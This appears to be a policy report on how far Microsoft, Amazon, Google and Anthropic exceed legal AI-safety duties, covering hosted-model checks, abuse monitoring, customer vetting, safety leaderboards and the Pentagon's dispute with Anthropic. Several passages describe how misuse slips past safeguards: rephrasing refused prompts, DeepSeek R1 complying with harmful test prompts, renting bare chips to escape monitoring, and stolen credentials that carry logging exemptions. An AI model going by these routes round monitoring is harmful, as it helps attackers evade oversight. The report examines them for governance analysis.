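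Microsoft has prepared for laws in this way before. The EU's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Before then, Microsoft sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find any product already on the market that the bans might cover. It then added the banned practices to its internal list of restricted uses and changed its contracts and sales guidance. It also drafted requirements for its own models while the EU's Code of Practice was still being written. These steps were sensible, but they were preparation for a law that had already passed and had fixed start dates.

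Proposed laws are different, because Microsoft goes beyond compliance if it adopts a rule from a bill that never passes and keeps it. But Microsoft can revise its Standard piece by piece, so it can also loosen individual requirements when a bill fails or a legislature repeals a duty. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules gives Microsoft an early opportunity to loosen the Standard, and future versions may show whether it did.

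Other parts of the programme predate the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Sensitive Uses team has taken more than 1,900 cases since 2019. Microsoft now also uses the team to identify products that may count as high-risk under new laws, so a voluntary programme is gradually taking on compliance work. The frontier safety frameworks that California now requires of large developers also began as voluntary documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind.

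### Sorting the work

The table below sorts the companies' main activities by how they compare with the legal minimum in December 2026. It treats each company as the developer of its own models and products. Companies have far fewer legal duties for models they only host.

| Activity | Status | Source and limit of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting general-purpose models and summarising their training data | Required now | EU AI Act; California also requires training-data summaries |
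| Screening products for banned uses | Required now | EU AI Act |
| Testing the largest models for severe dangers and reporting serious incidents | Required now | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk; older models have until August 2027 |
| Publishing and following a frontier safety framework | Required now | California, for large frontier developers; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | Required now | EU AI Act |
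| Teaching staff about AI | Required now | EU AI Act, which sets no particular level |
| Managing the risks of high-risk products, such as credit assessment | Required soon | EU AI Act, December 2027 |
| Giving information to customers who build high-risk systems | Required soon | EU AI Act, December 2027 |
| Paying for a yearly outside audit | Required soon | Illinois, 2028, for large frontier developers |
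| Reviewing generative AI launches of every size and purpose | Required by none of these laws | The laws single out certain uses and the largest models |
| Running a permanent red team for ordinary products | Required by none of these laws | As above |
| Vetting customers who want full control of the content filters | Required by none of these laws | No duty on a host to vet them |
| Certification, yearly company reports and research grants | Required by none of these laws | Voluntary standards and pledges |

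Most of this work, by volume, is probably voluntary. The legal duties already in force mostly concern models, and Microsoft names only a handful of its own new models in the 2026 report. The 2,500 launches were largely features and applications, and the law would not require a review of many of them. Reviews of those that count as high-risk will become compulsory in a year.

Microsoft and Amazon were marking AI-generated content before the EU required it in 2026. By 2023 Microsoft was attaching records of origin to the images its tools generated. By October 2025 Amazon was putting invisible watermarks in images, video and speech from its Nova models, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

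The voluntary activities also differ in what they reveal about motive. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, that cover some of their main AI products. A certificate shows buyers that an outside assessor has checked the company's management process, but it doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. Microsoft says organisations "increasingly need to demonstrate" responsible practice, and all three large hosts are certified, so a certificate looks more like an ordinary cost of selling to businesses than a sacrifice.

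Customer vetting is better evidence that providers do more than the law requires. Microsoft sells face recognition, synthetic copies of voices and full control over the content filters on its hosted OpenAI models only to customers it has approved. It may require them to register their intended use and later confirm that the information is still correct. The policy costs Microsoft revenue, because each refusal loses a sale and even approved customers have to wait. No statute in the table requires a host to vet customers before giving them control over content filters. Protecting its name is no doubt part of Microsoft's reason, especially with face recognition. The policy would count for more by the tests of cost and persistence if Microsoft disclosed how many applicants it turns away.

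### Staff and money

Microsoft's full-time responsible-AI staff grew more than its total responsible-AI staff. In May 2023, nearly 350 people there worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for Responsible AI Efforts* (2023). The Star reported a year later that the group had grown from 350 to 400 during 2023 and that more than half now worked on it full-time, which puts the full-time staff at more than 200. Part of the growth came from reassigning existing employees.

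The governance chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports give no such total. They describe the Council and the champions and include training figures. 99 per cent of employees have completed a conduct course that includes responsible AI, and sessions held since January 2026 have drawn more than 4,000 attendees, but few of these people review products as their job. The caseload nearly doubled between 2024 and the year to June 2026, and without a headcount outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft hired more reviewers, automated part of their work or gave each of them more to do.

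In March 2023, amid this growth, journalists reported that Microsoft had eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which had pioneered responsible AI at the company. Microsoft confirmed it in May. In a statement quoted in Fudzilla's *Microsoft fires those responsible for its AI ethics*, the company thanked the team for its "trailblazing work" and said it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Employees objected that the team had been essential.

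Both accounts may be true. Staff inside a product team know the product better than any central office and learn of a risky design early, when it is still easy to change. Their managers, though, are usually judged on whether the product ships. A separate team is slower and easier to ignore, but its members' next promotions don't depend on the launch. When Microsoft dissolved one team and added people elsewhere, it raised the headcount but may have made the advice less independent, which a staff total doesn't measure.

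A reviewer who opposes a popular launch takes a personal risk in either arrangement. The law has begun to help, since California's SB 53 includes whistleblower obligations for frontier developers, according to ZwillGen's summary. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover concerns about AI. The law took effect in the middle of that period, so the update may be at least partly compliance.

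Amazon's recent cuts were part of a wider retreat from building its own models. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports job losses across the division that works on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. The losses included jobs in post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Amazon said it was concentrating on the projects that matter most to customers. It is unclear whether any safety specialists lost their jobs.

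One closure did remove something that Amazon had presented as safety work. Its safety framework and its October 2025 filing with the OECD both listed the company's AGI lab among its investments in AI safety research. Amazon has since shut the lab, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models to bet*. The article describes Amazon as leaving a competition it had never led, and gives no sign that anyone there had lost interest in safety. The reason makes little difference to whether safety work lasts, because the research depended on a business plan and the lab closed when that plan changed.

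The sums are small compared with the companies' investments in AI. If each of Microsoft's 400 people cost $400,000 a year, a generous assumption given that many were part-time, the total would be $160 million. That is a little over 1 per cent of the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had reportedly invested in OpenAI by early 2025, before counting data centres. Amazon lists $5 million in computing credits for an American consortium that develops safety tests, £5 million for a British-led project on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and a share of a $20 million programme on fairness. Even if Amazon had paid for the whole fairness programme, the three would total less than 0.2 per cent of its $18 billion investment in Anthropic.

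These ratios leave out the companies' own engineers and testers, and safety work doesn't need to grow as fast as data centres, because one good test can serve many customers. Still, the ratios suggest that cost alone is a poor explanation for any gaps in the work. Doubling its 2023 responsible-AI staff would cost Microsoft about as much as a 1 per cent fall in the value of its OpenAI investment.

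### What the companies don't publish

None of the three companies publishes its budget for responsible-AI or safety work, how many launches its reviewers blocked or delayed, or how often an executive overruled those reviewers. Without those figures, outsiders can see that a review process exists and is in regular use, but not how often it changes a decision that affects revenue.

Amazon and Google both answered the standard questionnaire of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme backed by the G7 countries and run through the OECD. Brookings found that the scheme's flexibility helps many kinds of organisation take part but makes their answers hard to compare. Asked whether it reports AI incidents publicly, Amazon replied that it takes "a structured approach" and balances transparency against security, but it gave no number or example. It also limited most of its answers to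 its Nova models, so customers who use another developer's model on Amazon's cloud learn little from them.

Companies have fair reasons for some of this silence. A list of blocked products would reveal a company's plans to its rivals, and a detailed account of a dangerous flaw could help attackers. The number of refusals alone would also be easy to misread. A company that blocked nothing in a year might have reviewers who approve everything, or reviewers who step in so early that teams fix or abandon bad ideas before launch. If outsiders treated a high number as a good sign, managers could raise it by submitting projects they expected to be refused.

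Those reasons don't explain why the companies publish no totals at all. Microsoft already publishes totals for reports of faults in its AI products. It received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, escalated over 600 of them to full safety or security cases, and published a breakdown by type that includes the 28 per cent it judged to be no vulnerability. It could also publish how many of its 450 sensitive-use cases went ahead unchanged, went ahead with new conditions, or never launched, without naming any products. At least some of the necessary records should exist, because the new Standard calls for Microsoft teams to record the remaining risk and the reason for proceeding when they deploy another company's AI application.

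## Which of the models they host do cloud providers check?

Cloud providers mainly check the models they sell under their own terms and leave developers and customers to check most of the others. Microsoft is the clearest about this distinction. In its documentation for Foundry, the service Azure customers use to choose and run models, it says it has evaluated the models "sold directly by Azure" against its responsible-AI standards. It classes all others as "Non-Microsoft Products" and says it has not evaluated them. These include Anthropic's Claude models and the open models Microsoft lists from Hugging Face.

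Whether a cloud provider checks a model depends on who sells it and has little to do with how dangerous the model could be. Microsoft offers Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models in the world, on Foundry and puts it in the same class as an obscure open model from Hugging Face. Anthropic tests Claude, as the law now requires, but customers don't get a second assessment from a company that didn't build the model.

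Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety tests on every model, whoever sells it, and offers a tool that sends simulated attacks to the customer's application. An OpenAI model then labels the replies for hateful, sexual or violent content and a few other problems. The German bank could use the tool before launching its assistant, but Microsoft says it works best in English, and the bank's customers write in German. Like Amazon's filters, the tool doesn't measure whether a model could help someone design a weapon.

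### Who answers for a hosted model

On Amazon's Bedrock, a model's seller is often its developer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, but AWS itself as the seller of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AWS still treats Qwen as "Third-Party Content". If someone claims that a model's answer copied their work and sues the customer, AWS promises a defence only if the answer came from one of Amazon's own models or services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also makes customers responsible for everything they put into a model and get out of it.

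Google varies its monitoring by model. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes the heaviest logging for "Advanced AI", a list of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but no equivalent process for the other third-party models in Google's catalogue. As recently as September 2025, Google Cloud applied its abuse monitoring only to Google's own language models.

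| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Google's agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before listing | Yes for models sold by Azure; no for others | None promised in the service terms | None described in the monitoring rules |
| Default filters | On for models sold by Azure; Anthropic runs its own for Claude | The model's own training; Amazon's guardrails are optional | Built-in protections for Google's models; further tools are optional |
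| Abuse monitoring | Automated review of samples for models sold by Azure, then human review if needed | Automated; stores some traffic for certain OpenAI and Anthropic models | Automated for Google's models; logs everything for "Advanced AI" |
| Who can switch it off | Customers with a Microsoft account team, on approval | Eligible customers can ask AWS not to store their data | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from most prompt logging; some developers approve other exemptions |
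| Who answers under the contract | Microsoft's terms for models sold by Azure; Anthropic's for Claude; the model's licence for others | The seller's terms or the model's licence; the customer for inputs and outputs | The developer's terms for Claude |

These terms leave the bank with most of the risk. If it uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic supplies the model "as is" and expects the bank to judge whether the model's answers suit the bank's purpose. Anthropic will defend the bank against copyright claims, but it caps its liability for most other losses at the fees the bank paid over the previous 12 months. At a million requests a month, the cap would be $63,000. If the assistant misled thousands of customers about the cost of a loan, the bank would probably have to cover any losses above that itself.

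A host could also require customers to add safeguards. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recommended that six AI companies, including the three large hosts, strengthen safeguards for businesses that build on their models. Six months later, it reviewed the companies' public policies and found that none had made the changes, according to its summary of the follow-up report, *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*.

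### What the checks covered for DeepSeek and Grok

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download and run it. Microsoft listed it nine days later, and Amazon followed the next day. Microsoft announced that R1 had undergone red teaming and safety evaluations. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) reports that the company scans the most visible models it hosts for malware, software flaws and hidden backdoors. For R1, it also had experts examine the source code and attack the system.

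Those checks mostly protect Azure and its customers from the model. Microsoft explains that a model is ordinary software running in a sealed-off virtual machine, and that Azure never assumes such software is safe. A model that passes a malware scan can still give useful advice to a criminal. In the week Microsoft listed R1, researchers at Cisco reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful prompts they tried. Microsoft turned on its content filter for R1 by default, while Amazon recommended that customers add a guardrail.

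No AI statute required either host to test R1. Both had a clear commercial reason to move fast, because R1 was the most talked-about model in the world and every rival could offer it. DeepSeek's licence also let hosts sell access without paying DeepSeek. But when a host runs an open model itself, the developer can't see the traffic, so only the host or its customer can watch for misuse.

Microsoft took longer over Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had begun hosting the previous version, Grok 3, in May 2025, days after the Grok chatbot on X had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That gave Microsoft a reasonable defence for hosting Grok 3, since customers using a hosted model write their own instructions.

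In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI released Grok 4 a day later. Microsoft didn't offer Grok 4 to all Foundry customers until late September, after The Verge had reported that the posts made the company cautious. No law required the wait, and Microsoft gave up some weeks of sales. It also had its own reputation to protect, because it sold Grok directly and could hardly tell customers that the model was someone else's product. Microsoft eventually listed Grok 4, so the episode is stronger evidence that a host will delay a popular model than that it will refuse one.

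### How a host can spot misuse

Testing a model before launch can't show how customers will use it, so hosts also monitor use. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, describe what a host could examine: the time, size and origin of each request, the request itself, the model's answer and any data the system produces in between. Hosts already collect some of this because they bill by use.

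A host can derive warning signs from these records. In face recognition, a very high rate of requests could mean a customer is watching a whole population, and repeated searches for one face could mean it is tracking a person. A host can also compare a customer with its own past behaviour or with similar customers. Suppose the bank's assistant has answered questions in German about fees for a year, and one night its account sends 40,000 requests in English about flaws in web servers. Security staff ask such questions every day, so each request might look normal on its own, but the sudden change suggests someone has stolen the bank's password.

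Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue in *Position* (2026) that such signals work best together. A filter might flag a request about pathogens just as the account's use of computing power jumps. Together these could justify reading selected records, unless the host had verified that the customer was, say, a vaccine laboratory. The researchers are doubtful about computing power as a signal on its own, because it isn't clear that misuse will need enough of it to stand out.

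Hosts also cannot always tell who is using a model or why. Microsoft's abuse monitoring treats each customer's service as a whole, so everyone who uses a bank's assistant looks like one user. Microsoft offers a separate tool that ranks individual users by suspicious behaviour, but it works only if the bank attaches an identifier to each request. Intent is even harder to identify. AWS concedes that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malice from a legitimate business need, such as a police analyst studying threats.

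Cloud providers see the least when a customer rents bare machines and runs a downloaded model on them. Heim and colleagues found that a provider can probably tell whether such a customer is training a model or using one, and how much computing power it uses. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test. Someone who expects their use of a hosted model to attract attention can therefore rent chips from the same company and run an open model with less scrutiny.

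### Reasons to look away

European privacy law makes monitoring risky for hosts. Javadi and colleagues argue that when a host reads prompts to look for misuse, it probably becomes legally responsible for using any personal data in them for that purpose. Some prompts will contain sensitive details, such as a person's health or religion, which the host would probably need that person's explicit consent to process. But the host can't find out whose consent it needs without reading the prompt.

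Liability gives hosts another reason to be cautious about checking models. EU law protects companies that store other people's material from liability for illegal content they don't know about. Once they know, they must act quickly to remove it. Javadi and colleagues therefore suspected that cloud providers might prefer to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act has since eased this problem, because a company doesn't lose its protection merely by investigating in good faith. But it must still act on what it finds, and it's unclear whether a company that runs an AI model counts as merely storing someone else's material.

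Hosts have also made it a selling point that they see little of what customers do with the models. In April 2026 AWS was still telling Bedrock customers that its abuse detection was fully automated, that no person would read their prompts and that it stored neither prompts nor answers. According to InfoQ (2026), Bedrock got through companies' legal and security reviews because of the guarantee that developers never saw customers' data.

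### When customers refused to be watched

That promise became harder to keep on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required all users, including those who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. AWS warned Bedrock customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. No statute required Anthropic to keep the data, but it had a serious safety reason to do so. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread a task over many sessions and accounts, and that a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

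Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses objected. Many have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts before another company may hold their data. Microsoft withheld Fable 5 from its own employees while its lawyers studied the policy, although its cloud customers could already use the model, according to ThreatCluster, citing a report in The Verge.

Anthropic made concessions within three months. When it released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, it announced a system that will let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will check for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords, and send warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Until the system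 is ready, eligible customers can use the models without any stored records. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

AWS also changed its rules. By October it was keeping all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days unless a customer qualified for an exemption, and its staff could read what the software flagged. It no longer passed the records to Anthropic. Amazon had sold Bedrock partly on the promise that it wouldn't look at customers' traffic, but it now does some of the monitoring itself for the models that worry developers most.

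This case shows more clearly than the others here what customers want from a host. They pushed hard for privacy, and Anthropic had to weaken a safety measure for a time to keep them. But they didn't demand an end to monitoring. Large companies already watch their own staff for misconduct, and many wanted help watching AI agents too. The new design should suit a bank that fears a thief or a rogue employee. It will do less about a customer that is itself doing wrong, because the warnings go to that customer's own staff. To deal with such customers, Anthropic has to rely mainly on the filters and enforcement systems, which still apply to all traffic, according to its *Covered Models*.

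### Knowing who the customer is

Most customers pass only a light identity check. Opening an AWS account requires a valid email address and a valid way to pay. Microsoft requires no registration form for most of the models it sells. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock require customers to help verify who they are and what they are doing, but only if Anthropic asks. If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the account and may suspend customers who don't reply. A suspended fraudster could open another account with a new email address and another stolen card.

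The strictest checks apply to the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and runs a verification programme for customers who need Claude for security work that its filters would otherwise block. This is careful, and it also makes commercial sense, because checking only the few customers who want a hacking tool loses far fewer sales to rivals than asking every customer for identity papers would. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider broader know-your-customer rules for cloud providers incompatible with privacy law. Microsoft has nevertheless called for the law to require such checks.

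Large, familiar customers often get less scrutiny. Google exempts customers with a master agreement, the kind of contract big companies usually sign, from prompt logging on its ordinary models. Microsoft lets customers with their own account team apply to end the storage and human review of their prompts, though it has warned that this may make detection of misuse less accurate. The hosts have some reason to trust these customers, since they know them and can sue them. But Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved large companies' stolen credentials. An attacker who breaks into such an account also gets the company's exemptions from logging or review.

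### Cutting customers off

Hosts can suspend customers who break their rules, but they rarely name them. Microsoft named one in September 2025, when it said it had stopped providing certain storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported in August that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale, and Microsoft's investigation found evidence for parts of the report. Microsoft said its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and cited no law that required it to act.

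Microsoft's privacy commitments, which attract customers, kept it from reading the ministry's data, so it couldn't see what the ministry was doing. It relied on its own business records instead, and its president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company couldn't access.

Microsoft had commercial reasons both for and against refusing the unit. Employees had protested for months and the story was damaging the company's reputation, but refusing meant giving up part of a government customer's business. Microsoft kept the rest, including its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft lost some revenue and the unit was inconvenienced, but the surveillance continued.

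Amazon has refused some police business for longer. In June 2020, during protests in the United States over police violence, it stopped letting police use the face-comparison feature of Rekognition, its image-recognition service, in criminal investigations. It first announced the ban for one year, but the AWS terms still contained it in May 2026, with an exception for missing people. No federal law required the ban, and for six years Amazon has given up sales that other face-recognition companies were glad to make, which makes this the strongest example here of a host going beyond compliance. It probably helped that police departments were a small market for Amazon, and that news stories about wrongful arrests would have named the company.

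### A wide catalogue and a good name

A host that refuses a model loses the sales of that model and gives customers a reason to open an account elsewhere, because buyers like to find every model they might need in one place, under one contract and one bill. Microsoft advertised Claude on Foundry as "true frontier model choice" while Anthropic's newest models were the subject of an access dispute with the American government, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). A host with many suppliers can offer customers another model when one becomes unavailable.

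A refusal may also protect few people. Suppose a model that gives dangerous advice would earn a host $10 million a year, but nine in ten of the customers who want it would use a rival's cloud if the host refused. By refusing, the host would lose the $10 million and prevent at most a tenth of the harm. The model would become much harder to get only if all the large hosts refused, and if it were an open model, customers could still run it themselves.

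Hosts argue, however, that they compete on trust. A company that can get the same model from three clouds will choose the one it trusts, so a careless host should lose business. Microsoft ranks models by safety in its catalogue. This pressure exists, at least where the buyer's interests are at stake. When Microsoft made Claude generally available on Azure, Anthropic still processed customers' data, even where the model ran on Microsoft's machines. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports one practitioner's account of a Dutch bank that turned the service down.

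The Dutch bank's objection, however, concerned its own data. Buyers mostly pay to protect themselves. Stricter checks on the host's other customers do little for them, and they may have to undergo the same checks. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that also runs one of the largest clouds, question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

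## Do customers pay for safer AI?

Business customers pay for AI that keeps their data private and doesn't embarrass them. There is much less evidence that they pay to protect strangers. Self-interest explains part of the difference, but buyers who wanted a model that was safer for everyone would also struggle to identify one.

### Why unseen safety goes unsold

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains the problem using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their car is good but buyers don't, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

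The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose half of all developers test their models carefully. A year's use of a careful developer's model is worth $65,000 to the German bank and costs $50,000 to supply. A careless developer's model is worth $25,000 and costs $20,000. If the bank could tell them apart, it would pay $58,000 for the careful one. Because it can't, it will pay no more than the average value, $45,000, and the careful developer loses at least $5,000 on every sale. That developer either stops testing or leaves the market. Once the bank realises that only careless developers remain, it offers $25,000 at most.

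Akerlof noted that markets develop remedies, including guarantees and brand names. Guarantees are weak in hosted AI; Anthropic, for example, provides Claude "as is". Customers therefore have to rely mostly on brands, and a fault damages a brand only if people find out about it. The bank will learn within days that its assistant is rude, but it may take months to learn that the assistant leaked account balances, and it will probably never learn whether the same model would help a stranger make a nerve agent.

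### What a good name is worth

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when a reputation keeps a seller honest, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller who cuts quality secretly saves money at once, but loses the profit on future sales when customers find out and leave. In their simplest case every customer finds out and every customer leaves. Relaxing both assumptions gives a rough condition for keeping quality up:

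chance of being caught × share of profit lost when caught × value of future profit > saving from cheating

Suppose a host makes $10 million a year in profit from its model catalogue. If it values each year's money at 10 per cent less than the previous year's, those profits are worth about $100 million today. Skipping its safety tests would save $20 million in total. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how much depends on who notices the skipped tests.

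| Fault that the tests would have caught | Chance of being caught | Share of profit lost | Expected loss | Does skipping the tests pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks customers' data; customers can move easily | 80% | 50% | $40 million | No |
| Leaks customers' data; moving is expensive | 80% | 20% | $16 million | Yes |
| Helps criminals attack strangers | 10% | 10% | $1 million | Yes |

Klein and Leffler also showed that the price has to exceed the cost of honest production to keep sellers honest, because a seller with no profit margin has no profit to lose by cheating. A host that resells an open model almost at cost therefore earns too little from it to have much reason to protect its reputation. It may still want to protect the rest of its business, as the large cloud providers do.

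A developer also has some control over the chance of being caught, because publishing its test results makes its failures easier to find. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage secrecy as well as care, unless someone else does the testing.

### Microsoft's safety leaderboards

Microsoft took on some of that testing in June 2025. Its catalogue already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. Sarah Bird, the company's head of responsible AI, said a safety ranking would let customers "just directly shop and understand", according to Verdict. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes the version Microsoft launched.

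The main ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of prompts that ask for harmful content in seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, harassment and copyright violations. Each model's "attack success rate" is based on how often it produces what the prompt asked for, so lower is better. A chart plots this rate against the model's quality score. The bank could use it to look for the safest model that meets a minimum quality score, or the highest-quality model that stays below a maximum attack success rate.

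Five narrower rankings accompany the main one. Three split the HarmBench prompts into groups. The fourth uses ToxiGen, which tests how well a model recognises implied hate speech against 13 minority groups. The fifth uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and on which a high score is a bad sign.

These rankings measure some dangers to outsiders, which few products sold to customers do. But the main test is easy. Microsoft explains in its documentation that it sends the HarmBench prompts directly, with no attack strategies, and switches off its own guardrails. The ranking therefore shows which models refuse a blunt request. A criminal whose first request fails will rephrase it, and a model that ranks well could still comply on the third attempt.

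The same knowledge can lower a model's ranking on the weapons benchmark and raise its ranking for quality, because Microsoft's quality score includes tests of chemistry and scientific reasoning. A drug company choosing a research assistant would probably want the model that knows more chemistry.

Microsoft warns that no single public benchmark covers all of safety, and that many benchmarks are saturated, meaning most models score so well that the test no longer separates them. It also gives priority to models that Azure sells directly, which it already evaluates, so customers may get the least information about the models Microsoft has checked least. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gives it an interest in how OpenAI's models rank, although outsiders can check the results by rerunning public benchmarks.

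Neither Liu's launch post nor Microsoft's documentation reports whether the rankings changed what anyone bought. Microsoft bills customers for their use of each model, so it could compare how sales of high-ranked and low-ranked models changed after June 2025, allowing for price and quality. Until it publishes such a comparison, the leaderboards show that Microsoft expected some customers to care about safety, but not that those customers paid for it.

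### What an ISO certificate covers

Before a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor checks whether it has and follows procedures for finding AI risks, assigning responsibility for them and correcting problems. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, so two companies can both pass even if one's model gives harmful answers much more often.

Microsoft's certificate covers Foundry Models and Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. In its announcement, Microsoft names the certifier as Mastermind, which is accredited by the International Accreditation Service. This is a real outside check, though companies normally pay their own certifiers. Microsoft presents the certificate as proof that the services "prioritize responsible innovation", which goes further than the standard does. The certificate covers how Microsoft runs Foundry, where it also sells models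 it hasn't evaluated, such as Claude.

The certificate is still useful to the bank. Microsoft tells customers that they can rely on its certified controls in their own compliance work, which should save the bank some paperwork and help it answer its regulators. That makes the certificate worth paying for, but as a way to reduce compliance costs. Amazon and Google are certified too, so the certificate can't help the bank choose between the three. It mainly gives them an advantage over smaller hosts that can't afford the audit.

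### What buyers ask for

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether companies would pay for safety. Executives can rate "responsible AI" as very important without committing any money to it, and the firms with most reason to commission such surveys sell responsible-AI products. There is little evidence from better tests, which would offer buyers pairs of models that differ in price, quality and safety record, and measure how much extra they would pay for the safer one. These tests would need to separate safety for the buyer from safety for everyone else, because a bank might pay 10 per cent more to avoid leaks and nothing to prevent attacks on strangers.

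For *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), researchers at the nonprofit institute RAND, interviewed people in business and civil society and ran five tabletop exercises. They conclude that major purchasers could reward careful developers by writing safety criteria into their procurement rules. This is a recommendation, and it doesn't show that many purchasers do so now.

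A demanding customer can get more testing than the standard service includes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), before the American military approves a new version of Claude for use, both the military and the cloud providers that supply the model test it for security and evaluate its answers to realistic prompts. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. Microsoft's ordinary customers get no such evaluation of Claude, so cloud providers can evidently arrange more testing when a buyer insists. However, the tests protect the military's own operations, and the military soon objected to a safeguard meant to protect other people.

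### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed some work that it forbids for other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans depended on the military's compliance, because Anthropic couldn't see or block what it did with Claude.

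That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law wasn't written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and gave it three days to agree, but Anthropic refused.

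On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* reported. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

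Two courts have since ruled differently on the designation, under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, but confirmed that the department may choose any AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States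 Department of War*.

Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue, which Particle News reported as roughly $14 billion in February. The ban on contractors was the main threat because it gave thousands of other customers a reason to leave. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

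Anthropic's refusal meets the three tests for going beyond the law. No law required the two limits, they put a great deal of money at risk, and Anthropic kept them after they became expensive. The dispute also shows how a large buyer can make such limits riskier for other companies. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. A cloud provider that sells to the Pentagon can conclude that it faces the same choice over its own terms of use.

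In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This has some merit, because an elected government, unlike Anthropic, answers to voters for how it wages war. But the argument depends on the law already protecting outsiders well enough, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that it doesn't.

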